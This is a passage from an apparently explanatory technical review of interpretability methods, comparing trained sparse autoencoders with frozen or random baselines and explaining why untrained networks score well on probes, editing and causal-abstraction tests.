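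In a more realistic version, the rarest features were active about three times in a million and the most common about six times in a hundred. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

Recovery is low partly because it gives every feature equal weight, while explained variance depends mostly on the common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE that found only those could still explain much of the variance. The test with equal frequencies is stronger evidence against using explained variance to judge whether an SAE found the right features, because the SAEs in that test explained two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the right directions.

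### Three frozen baselines

Nobody has a list of true features for a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three frozen baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps its random decoder directions throughout training. The encoder learns when to use each one.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps its random encoder weights, so each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Training sets the latents' thresholds and the decoder.
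- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can move its decoder directions, but only a limited distance. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has dropped below 0.8.

They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 latents per dimension.

The comparison uses four scores, including explained variance, interpretability and sparse probing. For interpretability, a language model described 200 latents and then judged which of 100 snippets would activate each one. For sparse probing, the probe could use only the single best latent.

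The fourth score, causal editing, comes from RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Researchers encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE. They train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, then put the decoded result back into the network. If the fact to change is the country, the network should place Paris in Japan but still complete a sentence about its language with "French".

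RAVEL averages how often the targeted fact changes as intended and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. An edit that garbles the activation can score below 0.5.

The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

| SAE | Explained variance, Gemma layer 12 | Probing, Gemma layer 12 | Editing, Gemma layer 12 | Explained variance, Llama | Probing, Llama | Editing, Llama |
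|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The Frozen Decoder in this table is only partly random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. More of the directions therefore point where activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, its explained variance on Gemma's layer 12 fell from 0.570 to 0.430.

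On Gemma's layer 12, the trained BatchTopK SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.90, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder had 0.88. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Even so, some of the best latents from the frozen baselines had quite abstract descriptions, such as terms for measurements and quantities.

TopK's success with artificial features didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

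### How close is the match?

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing.

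Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, and an edit with no effect scores about 0.5 on RAVEL. Subtracting these levels also changes the comparison. On Gemma's layer 12, the trained SAE is 0.22 above the no-effect level on editing, while the Frozen Decoder is only 0.05 above it. On Llama and on Gemma's layer 19, even the trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53. Their edits hardly work there, so a baseline can match them without editing well.

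Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the differences between trained SAEs and their frozen variants were significant. For each score, they made 30 comparisons, covering three network layers, two kinds of SAE (BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and five frozen variants. There were five variants because the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder were each tested with two kinds of random initialization. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing.

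With three training runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. However, the trained SAE had the higher average in all 30 comparisons on probing and in 28 of 30 on editing. Both exceptions involved Soft-Frozen Decoders.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder also accounts for many of the non-significant results. It was never significantly worse than the trained SAE on editing, and was significantly worse on probing in only two of six comparisons. Excluding it, trained SAEs were significantly better in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. These counts slightly overstate the trained SAEs' advantage, because they aren't corrected for the number of tests and they include one Frozen Decoder whose training failed completely.

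The gap in probing generally widens when the probe can use five latents. On Gemma's layer 12, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.849 with five latents, the Frozen Decoder 0.797 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.723. The paper reports no significance tests for these scores, but applying its test to the published averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.003 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

"Match" therefore fairly describes the Soft-Frozen Decoder's editing scores and, roughly, its interpretability score, but not frozen SAEs in general. In their first version, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a network's mechanisms. In the version listed for ICML 2026, they make the narrower claim that current metrics can't certify that SAEs do. They also advise researchers to read the gap on each metric separately instead of declaring an overall pass or fail.

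### How random is the Soft-Frozen Decoder?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction, but it leaves a lot of room for learning. At the limit, a decoder direction d has the form

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where d₀ is the random starting direction and u is a direction perpendicular to it. All three have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training cannot change the first term, but it can choose u freely from the other 2,303 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations.

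Suppose the network represents a feature along a direction f perpendicular to d₀. Training can set u = f, which gives the latent a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so the latent can be about 29 times as well aligned with the feature as chance would make it. About half of all latents start at 90 degrees or less from any given feature, and all of these can reach a cosine similarity of at least 0.6.

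Korznikov and colleagues draw a different conclusion from a probability bound. The chance that a given feature lies within a cosine similarity of τ of one random starting direction in n dimensions is at most

exp(−nτ²/2)

For n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, this is about 10⁻³²⁰. Multiplying by the SAE's 73,728 latents gives about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶, so the SAE will almost certainly have no latent that can point exactly along the feature. But the bound still allows a latent to have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, so it doesn't support Korznikov and colleagues' inference that the decoder is unlikely to align with features beyond chance.

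Several latents together can do better. Suppose 16 equally active latents have u = f. Their learned parts add up to 16 × 0.6 = 9.6 along f. Their fixed parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.8 × √16 = 3.2. The sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with f. An SAE with 160 active latents could contain groups like this, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't test whether they form.

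They did test tighter limits. The table also includes their fully trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder with uniformly random directions, which is the same baseline except that its directions can't move. All scores are for BatchTopK on Gemma's layer 12.

| Lowest cosine similarity allowed | Length of the free part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
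| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare the three soft limits and note that probing and editing scores change little between them. The first row is evidence against their interpretation of the editing scores. A free part of length 0.31 raises the editing score by 0.12, three quarters of the distance from the Frozen Decoder to the trained SAE, and closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance. Editing and explained variance therefore depend heavily on the learned part of the decoder, even though it is small.

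Their own explanation is "lazy training", in which an SAE improves its reconstruction by making small adjustments to parts that stay close to their random starting values. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, many directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting values. They don't report how far the directions had moved by the end of training.

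The Soft-Frozen Decoder is a weak null model for learned directions because it lets them turn by up to 37 degrees, the angle whose cosine is 0.8. It therefore tests whether reaching a given score requires larger turns. The Frozen Decoder is a better test of whether the directions need to be learned at all.

### What the scores can detect

Freezing the decoder can directly test only scores that depend on the decoder. Chanin (2026) checked whether the SAEBench scores do in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, using one of Google's released SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One control shuffled the SAE's decoder directions, so each latent was active on the same text as before but added another latent's direction. Another control replaced all the weights with random ones and set a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

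| Test | Released SAE | Shuffled decoder | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

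Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or interpretability scores, because these depend only on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Decoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder have fully trained encoders, so their good scores on these two tests are not evidence that random latents are interpretable.

An SAE with a random decoder can still have informative latents, because its encoder is trained to work with that decoder. These latents identified concepts about as well as a normal SAE's. To test the latents, the relevant baseline is the Frozen Encoder, which makes the part that computes them random. On Gemma's layer 12, its advantage over guessing in single-latent probing was more than a third smaller than the trained SAE's, and most of its latents had low interpretability scores.

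The fully random SAE did clearly worse than the released one on all six tests. Its probing score of 0.744 was still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Chanin warns that a reader could mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

Chanin also measured how much scores vary between runs of the same test on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation across five runs, two single scores must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. For single-latent probing, s was 0.009, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues' headline gap on this test, 0.692 against 0.721, is smaller. Their averages over three runs are more reliable than single scores, but the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across those runs.

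For auto-interpretability, the smallest reliable difference was 0.016 when the test used 1,000 latents. Korznikov and colleagues used 200 latents and a single run, so their gap of 0.02 could easily be noise. The real difference could also be larger.

The tests also often fail to separate trained SAEs from one another. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and a different variant scored best on single-latent probing in each repetition. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of the metrics. It also means two SAEs with similar scores may not be equally good.

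Two SAEBench tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, can be misleading. With 500 latents removed at a time, scores on both fell as Chanin's SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, recommends against using either test. SAEs from an untrained Pythia-1B beat those from the trained network on targeted probe perturbation, but given the test's problems, that result deserves little weight.

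Even when a latent's effect is measured directly, the unit of measurement can determine whether trained latents look better or worse than random ones. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed single latents from the activations and measured how much the network's predictions changed. The rarest tenth of a trained SAE's latents had about 0.68 times the effect of comparably rare latents in a random SAE, but about 1.69 times the effect when each effect was divided by the size of the vector removed. Both differences were statistically significant.

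### Baselines that need no SAE

K-means is a simpler baseline for explained variance. It sorts activations into K clusters and replaces each activation with the average of its cluster. This is like an SAE that has K latents but can use only one at a time, always at the same strength.

In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, K-means explained 72–87% of the variance, using about 4,000 and 16,000 clusters to match the number of latents in the SAEs. Basic SAEs explained a similar share, and better ones often exceed 90%. An attempt to reproduce the result on Pythia gave about 60%. On GPT-2, clustering explained about 87% and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%.

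K-means couldn't do this on activations without structure. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions. If they were Gaussian noise with equal variance in every dimension, 16,384 clusters could explain very little. Naming one cluster takes log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits, and information theory limits the explained variance to

1 − 2^(−2 × 14/512) ≈ 0.04

The much higher scores on real activations must come from regularities in the data, such as a few directions that account for most of the variance. SAEs can exploit the same regularities. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that activations are sums of many rarely active features, because K-means comes fairly close to SAEs without assuming this.

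*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) makes a similar comparison for sparse probing. It builds a dictionary of 16,000 concepts from the network's final matrix, without training an SAE or running any text through the network. Probes on this dictionary achieved 92–100% of the advantage over guessing that probes on a trained SAE had, and matched them when allowed to use 50 concepts. This isn't a random baseline, because the final matrix is learned during the network's training. But it is evidence that probes can score well without anything that training an SAE adds.

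### An editing test that separates frozen SAEs

Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of Korznikov and colleagues. The closest thing is Shi and colleagues' survey, which compares Korznikov's results with an earlier experiment where a frozen decoder did badly.

That experiment is from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", and earlier work had identified the parts of the network that produce it. Makelov and colleagues changed one property of the sentence, such as a name or the order of the names, and recorded the activations for both versions. They then tried to turn one set of activations into the other by removing or adding at most two, four or six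 latents. An edit succeeded if the network then made the same prediction as with the other version's real activations.

The reference dictionaries were built by averaging the activations for each name and each word order. Swapping a single entry gave the right prediction more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on sentences of this type did less well, but they could still be used to change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that completes the sentence. SAEs trained on the same sentences with frozen decoders did much worse.

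This test limits the number of latents, which probably explains why it separates the two when RAVEL sometimes doesn't. Enough random directions can approximate almost any change to an activation, so an edit that is allowed to use many of them is a weak test of whether any single direction is right. Korznikov and colleagues don't mention a limit on how many latents RAVEL's mask can copy.

Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on general web text, as people normally do, and these did only about as well as the frozen ones, often needing 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect. The comparison is uneven, because the frozen SAEs were trained on the same type of sentence as the test uses, and Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned any of their SAEs thoroughly. Nobody has yet run the same test on the larger SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used.

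## Why untrained networks score well

An untrained network's random layers mostly leave the information in a text usable by probes and SAEs. Random matrices preserve a surprising amount of it, and the transformer's design protects what they preserve and adds to it.

### Random matrices roughly preserve distances

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from the 1980s, describes what multiplication by a random matrix does to a set of points. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, states it roughly as follows. For any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a map f into m dimensions, with m proportional to (ln n)/ε², such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

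(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

A suitably scaled random matrix, drawn without looking at the points, has this property with good probability, regardless of how many dimensions the points started with.

Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, quote a version that gives the number of dimensions explicitly, before tightening it:

m ≥ 24 ln n / (3ε² − 2ε³)

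Suppose the points are the embeddings of 50,000 tokens, about the size of Pythia's vocabulary, and squared distances may change by up to 20%. Then ln n is 10.82, and m = 24 × 10.82 / (0.12 − 0.016), or about 2,500 dimensions. Pythia-6.9B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which is enough to keep all 1.25 billion squared distances within 20% of their original values. Using all 4,096 reduces the tolerance to about 15%. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, which guarantee only that squared distances stay within about 50%.

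The number of dimensions needed grows slowly with the number of points. For a tolerance of 10%, scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, which computes this bound, gives 7,894 dimensions for 10,000 points and 11,841 for a million.

The lemma works because the squared length of a randomly projected vector is a sum of many random terms, whose variations largely average out. Let W have m rows, with independent entries drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Each coordinate of Wx then has mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/m, so the sum of the m squared coordinates, which is the squared length of Wx, equals ‖x‖² on average. For a vector of length 1, this squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, divided by m, as Jain (2026) notes in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*. Its standard deviation is therefore √(2/m),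 which is about 2% for 4,096 dimensions and 6% for 512. The same holds for the difference between two embeddings, so a typical distance changes much less than the lemma allows for the worst pair.

Wider networks therefore preserve the geometry of their inputs better. This may be another reason random networks came closer to trained ones in the larger Pythia models, though nobody has tested it.

### What this means for a linear probe

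Random matrices also roughly preserve dot products. In Freksen's version, the dot product of two vectors changes by at most ε times the product of their lengths. Suppose a probe with weights w separates nouns from verbs in the embeddings by the sign of w·x. After a random matrix W has transformed the embeddings, the probe can use the weights Ww:

|(Ww)·(Wx) − w·x| ≤ ε‖w‖‖x‖

If w·x is at least 0.2‖w‖‖x‖ away from zero for every word, a tolerance of 0.15 can't change any signs, so the new probe labels every word as the old one did. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (2012) proves a theorem of this kind for data that a linear boundary separates with a margin.

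The argument is even simpler when W is square, because a random square matrix almost certainly has an inverse. A probe with weights (W⁻¹)ᵀw then gives exactly the same output as before, whatever the margin. But some of those weights may be very large, and a probe fitted on limited data may not find them. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which may partly explain why random layers lowered the score for place names in the Pythia experiment.

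The simple functions between matrices distort the input more than the matrices do. If two perpendicular vectors pass through a very wide random layer with ReLU, the cosine similarity of the outputs is about 1/π, or 0.32, because ReLU makes every coordinate positive or zero and so pushes all outputs towards a common direction. The similarity rises to 0.49 after a second such layer and to about 0.87 after ten. Vectors that started further apart stay further apart, and a probe can subtract what they all share, but the differences it needs become a smaller and smaller part of the activation.

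### The residual stream keeps a copy of the token

Transformers largely avoid this problem thanks to the residual stream. If x is a token's embedding and u₁, u₂ and so on are the layers' outputs, the activation after layer L is

x + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L

The embedding remains one term of the sum, whatever the layers compute. How easily a probe can read it depends on how large the other terms are.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, calculated the size of these terms for the first attention layer of a random transformer with GPT-style weights and 768 dimensions. Each coordinate of the embedding has a variance of 0.0004, and each coordinate of the attention output at the m-th token has a variance of about 0.094/m. At the hundredth token this is 0.00094, so the attention output is the larger term,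 but the sum of the two still has a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the token's own embedding. Its similarity with an unrelated token's embedding would typically be about 0.04, and the best match among 50,000 unrelated tokens would reach only about 0.17, so a readout can easily identify the token.

Later layers add more terms, so the embedding's share shrinks, but token identity seems to survive nearly to the top of real random networks. In Pythia-6.9B with random layers and trained embeddings, Heap and colleagues found a latent at layer 28 that was active on the token "lat" in the otherwise unrelated words "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

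### Random attention adds position

The residual stream also carries forward what the random layers add, including information that was never in the embeddings. Chi and colleagues showed this with a transformer that had no positional embeddings, the vectors that normally encode each token's position. They froze its weights at their random initial values and fed it sequences of 512 random vectors instead of text. They then used a small probe to predict each vector's position from the activations.

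Always guessing the middle of the sequence gives an average error of 128 positions. The probe did better, and its error fell as the number of random layers increased. The input contained no information about position, so all of the probe's success came from the architecture.

In a random network, attention weights are nearly equal because the scores that determine them differ very little. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention output at position m is roughly an average of m vectors, transformed by random matrices. Averaging m independent vectors divides the variance by m, so the outputs get smaller along the sequence, and a probe can use their size to estimate a token's position.

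The formula also predicts that position is harder to read from the variance later in the sequence. The variance halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between positions 500 and 501. In BERT, every token can attend to the whole sequence, so the variance is the same everywhere and carries no information about position. Chi and colleagues found the same shrinking variance in the lowest layer of a trained transformer without positional embeddings, though higher layers departed from the pattern. A probe that finds position in the lowest layer of such a network may therefore be using a signal that training didn't create.

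### Random features let a readout build new functions

Random layers can preserve or average their inputs, and they can also help a linear probe compute functions that no linear probe could compute from the embeddings.

Let a be 1 if a sentence's subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and let b be the same for its verb. The sentence has an agreement error when exactly one of them is 1. No linear function of a and b can detect this error. Such a function would have to be positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the two pairs of points have the same midpoint, so a linear function must have the same average over each pair.

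Now suppose a random layer happens to contain these two units:

h₁ = ReLU(0.7a − 1.2b)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.9a + 0.4b)

The first unit, h₁, is 0.7 when only the subject is plural and 0 otherwise. The second, h₂, is 0.4 when only the verb is plural and 0 otherwise. The linear readout h₁/0.7 + h₂/0.4 is therefore 1 for every agreement error and 0 for every correct sentence. Neither unit was trained. When weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, one unit in eight behaves like h₁ and another one in eight like h₂, so a layer of 50 random units has a 99.7% chance of containing both kinds.

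This could explain why Conneau and colleagues' probe was better at finding intruder words with an untrained LSTM than with averaged embeddings, which barely beat guessing, but nobody has checked.

Engineers have used the idea deliberately. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trace it to reservoir computing, in which a random network processes the input and only a simple readout is trained. They also cite early image-recognition work in which a linear readout of a random one-layer convolutional network did about as well as a fully trained network.

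The method needs more random units as the function gets more complicated. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and an arbitrary function of all twenty could need about as many random units. A readout with too few suitable units may fit the training examples without learning the rule. Zhong and Andreas saw this when they trained only the final matrix of a random transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199. It got 47.9% of the training examples right but only 0.4% of new ones, about the same as guessing.

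### Sparse structure survives a random matrix

SAEs look for something more specific than a boundary between two classes, namely a sum of a few feature directions. Heap and colleagues point out that if the input to a random matrix has this form, so does the output. Write the input as

x = Dz + n

where the columns of D are the feature directions, z is a vector with few non-zero entries, and n is noise. Multiplying by W gives

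Wx = (WD)z + Wn

The vector z is the same in both equations, so each feature is active on the same inputs and to the same degree as before, but its direction is now a column of WD. For example, suppose the only active feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, so that x = (3, 4). If W has the rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), then Wx = (11, 1), which is 5 times the feature's new direction, (2.2, 0.2).

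An SAE could therefore find the same latents after the random matrix as before it. The new directions also stay distinct in a wide network, because random matrices roughly preserve the angles between the original ones.

Token embeddings are the extreme case. Let the columns of D be the embeddings of all tokens, and let z have a single 1 that marks the current token. Then x = Dz exactly, and each token still has one direction after multiplication by W. The same is true of random embeddings, as long as a token gets the same one each time. This is consistent with the many single-token latents in SAEs trained on random networks, and with the failure of the control in which tokens had no consistent embedding.

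The derivation covers only multiplication by a matrix. If only one feature is active, ReLU just gives it another new direction, because ReLU(5v) = 5 ReLU(v). With two active features, applying ReLU to their sum can give a different result from applying it to each one and then adding. For example, the vectors (1, −1) and (−0.5, 2) add up to (0.5, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU to each one first and then adding gives (1, 2). Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether sparse structure survives a random layer with ReLU.

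### Do random layers preserve sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They built 256-dimensional vectors from 512 feature directions, with about five features active at a time, and passed them through a random two-layer MLP. They then trained separate SAEs on the MLP's inputs and outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation but no features.

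With a well-chosen sparsity penalty, SAEs trained on the inputs recovered the true features almost perfectly. The outputs have no known true features, so the researchers measured their sparsity indirectly, by varying the penalty and recording how much variance the SAE explained at each level of sparsity. The data look sparse if an SAE can explain much of the variance with little activity.

The data with features looked much sparser than the noise before the MLP, but the difference was small afterward. Both outputs looked fairly sparse, so the MLP had apparently made the noise look as if it had features too.

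Heap and colleagues then tested GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text. The GloVe vectors looked sparser than matching noise, but the gap was smaller than for the artificial data. Both the vectors and the noise looked sparser after passing through a random MLP. This experiment used a single random seed. They also list Pythia's own embeddings among the inputs but show results only for GloVe, so the most relevant comparison is missing.

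They hypothesize that the text already has sparse structure that random layers preserve, or that random layers amplify such structure or even create it. They present the toy models as evidence that both explanations are plausible, and leave deciding between them to future work.

The evidence that random layers create superposition is weaker than it looks, because data can be easier to reconstruct without containing sparse features. A random matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. If Gaussian noise with equal variance in 256 dimensions is multiplied by a random square matrix, its effective dimension falls to about 128 by a common measure (the squared sum of the variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of their squares). The result is still Gaussian noise, but an SAE can explain more of it with the same number of latents. To separate this effect from superposition,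 the researchers would also need to test Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the MLP's outputs.

Sparsity created by the random layers also can't explain the high auto-interpretability scores by itself. A description can predict a latent's activity only if that activity depends on the text. If random layers turned noise into sparse latents, those latents might raise explained variance, but they would still be active at arbitrary places and score at chance. Preservation of structure already in the input explains the interpretability scores better, because it accounts for latents that follow particular tokens.

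### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas asked what a random transformer could compute if its inputs were tailored to it. They froze the attention and MLP weights at their random initial values and trained only the token embeddings, the positional embeddings and the final matrix. Their main experiments used two-layer transformers with 1,024 dimensions. For modular addition, they trained about 200,000 parameters and left 25 million random.

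They chose four tasks:

- **Modular addition.** Add two numbers modulo 199.
- **Needle in a haystack.** Read up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then give the value that belonged to a certain marker.
- **Decimal addition.** Add two ten-digit numbers, digit by digit.
- **Parenthesis balancing.** Decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts, in per cent.

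| Task | Everything trained | Random layers, trained embeddings and final matrix | The same with 16 dimensions | Only the final matrix trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 17.7 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 27.3 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 92.3 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 |

The random layers were good enough for every task. The fully trained network scored only 92.3% on parenthesis balancing, probably because its training settings were poorly chosen. On decimal addition, the random layers beat a fully trained LSTM, which got 53.0%. Parenthesis balancing is the least impressive of the four results, since a transformer whose attention could only add up everything so far reached 97.3%.

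The networks also resembled fully trained ones internally. On the haystack task, a head in the first layer linked each value to its marker, and a head in the second layer linked the final query to the right value. Fully trained transformers solve such tasks with a similar arrangement, known as an induction head. On modular addition, the learned embeddings formed a circle, as they do in fully trained networks.

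Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. A random network with 1,024 dimensions transforms different low-dimensional parts of its space in different ways, some of them useful by chance. Training the embeddings moves the tokens into a part where the random layers already come close to doing the task. Modular addition, for example, needs at most six dimensions in a two-layer transformer. In the network with random layers, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variance after the first layer, compared with 22% in the fully trained network. The ten most variable neurons accounted for about 3%, so the computation wasn't confined to a few neurons.

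The variance data don't always fit this pattern neatly. On the haystack task, variance was more concentrated in the fully trained network, where ten directions accounted for 84% of the first layer's variance, compared with 30% in the random network.

Width matters because a narrow random network offers few transformations to choose from. With 16 dimensions, a fully trained network scored 97.2% on modular addition, while one with random layers scored 1.3%. Another test trained the embeddings of a random transformer to make it imitate a second random transformer. The error rose sharply as the second transformer's width increased from 12 to 16 and then 32 dimensions, even when the first was much wider.

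### Limits of the random layers

Networks with random layers did much worse on tasks that need a lot of stored information. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained networks with 128 dimensions to memorise them. The fully trained network learned 80.5% of the answers, and the one with random layers learned 4.5%. The network with random layers also stored less per trainable weight, 0.41 bits against 2.88, so having fewer weights to train doesn't fully explain the gap.

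Language falls between these cases. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, a fully trained transformer reached a loss of 1.35. The best network with random layers reached 2.64, meaning it gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 7%, compared with 26% for the trained transformer. It had about 10 million trainable parameters but did only about as well as a fully trained transformer with 0.7 million. Networks with four random layers did worse than those with two. The best network's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but made little sense. In one, a boy's tower falls on the floor, the boy falls too and hurts his knee, and "Max cried and came to him."

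Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before training and need only a suitable encoding of the input. That is a fair reading if "present" means available to someone who can choose the embeddings. The memorisation result supports it, because embeddings that can store so few arbitrary answers are unlikely to solve the other tasks with lookup tables. But an ordinary untrained network can't add, since its embeddings are random too. Training a readout on top of them left accuracy on modular addition at chance.

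The experiment therefore doesn't directly explain why probes and SAEs do well on untrained networks, because the embeddings in those baselines aren't adjusted to suit the random layers, as they were in the experiment. Heap and colleagues also point out this difference. Baselines that keep the trained embeddings and re-randomise the layers don't match the experiment either, because those embeddings were trained to fit the original layers.

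Zhong and Andreas's results show that a network can carry out an algorithm without any trace of it in the inner weights. Networks performed all four tasks reliably across random starts, so the same random layers could presumably serve for any of them. Someone who inspected only those layers would see noise and couldn't tell whether the network added numbers or balanced parentheses. Zhong and Andreas therefore doubt that researchers can understand what a network has learned by looking at its weight matrices without also studying its behaviour on natural data.

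### What an untrained network's score contains

An untrained network's activations already encode each token's identity, a mixture of the tokens before it, its approximate position, and many random functions of all these. The network's score on a probing task or an SAE metric therefore reflects structure from both the input and the architecture, and you can't tell from the score alone how much comes from each.

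Researchers can estimate parts of the mixture by running the same probe on the embeddings and by feeding noise to the random network, as Chi and colleagues did. The two results won't generally add up to the full score. For example, a random unit that detects agreement errors depends on both the information in the words and a layer that combines it.

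## Causal tests and circuit searches on random networks

Even when a probe is accurate, the network may never use the information the probe finds, and the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. Causal tests seemed to avoid both problems. The researcher changes an activation while the network is running, and the network's own later layers turn the change into an output. If replacing part of an activation makes a sentence continue with "is" instead of "are", the network must use something in that part. Untrained networks can also pass such tests, depending on how much freedom the researcher has in choosing what to change, even though they have no skill for the change to redirect and so should fail.

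### A worked interchange

Many of these tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some rule translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and if setting a variable in the algorithm changes the output in the same way as making the corresponding change inside the network.

Take the task of computing (a AND b) OR c, where each input is 0 or 1. One algorithm does it in two steps:

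m = a AND b

y = m OR c

Now take a network with three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(c)

h₃ = ReLU(a − b)

The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0.5 and ignores h₃. To test whether h₁ plays the role of m, the researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is (0, 1, 0), for which m and y are both 0, and the source is (1, 1, 0), for which both are 1. Running the algorithm on the base with m taken from the source gives y = 1 OR 0 = 1. Running the network on the base with h₁ taken from the source gives h₁ + h₂ = 1 + 0 = 1, so the network also outputs 1 and agrees with the algorithm on this pair.

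Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs on which they agree. With eight possible inputs there are 64 pairs.

| Unit swapped in place of m | Pairs that agree | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, which computes a AND b | 64 | 1.00 |
| h₃, which the output ignores | 52 | 0.81 |
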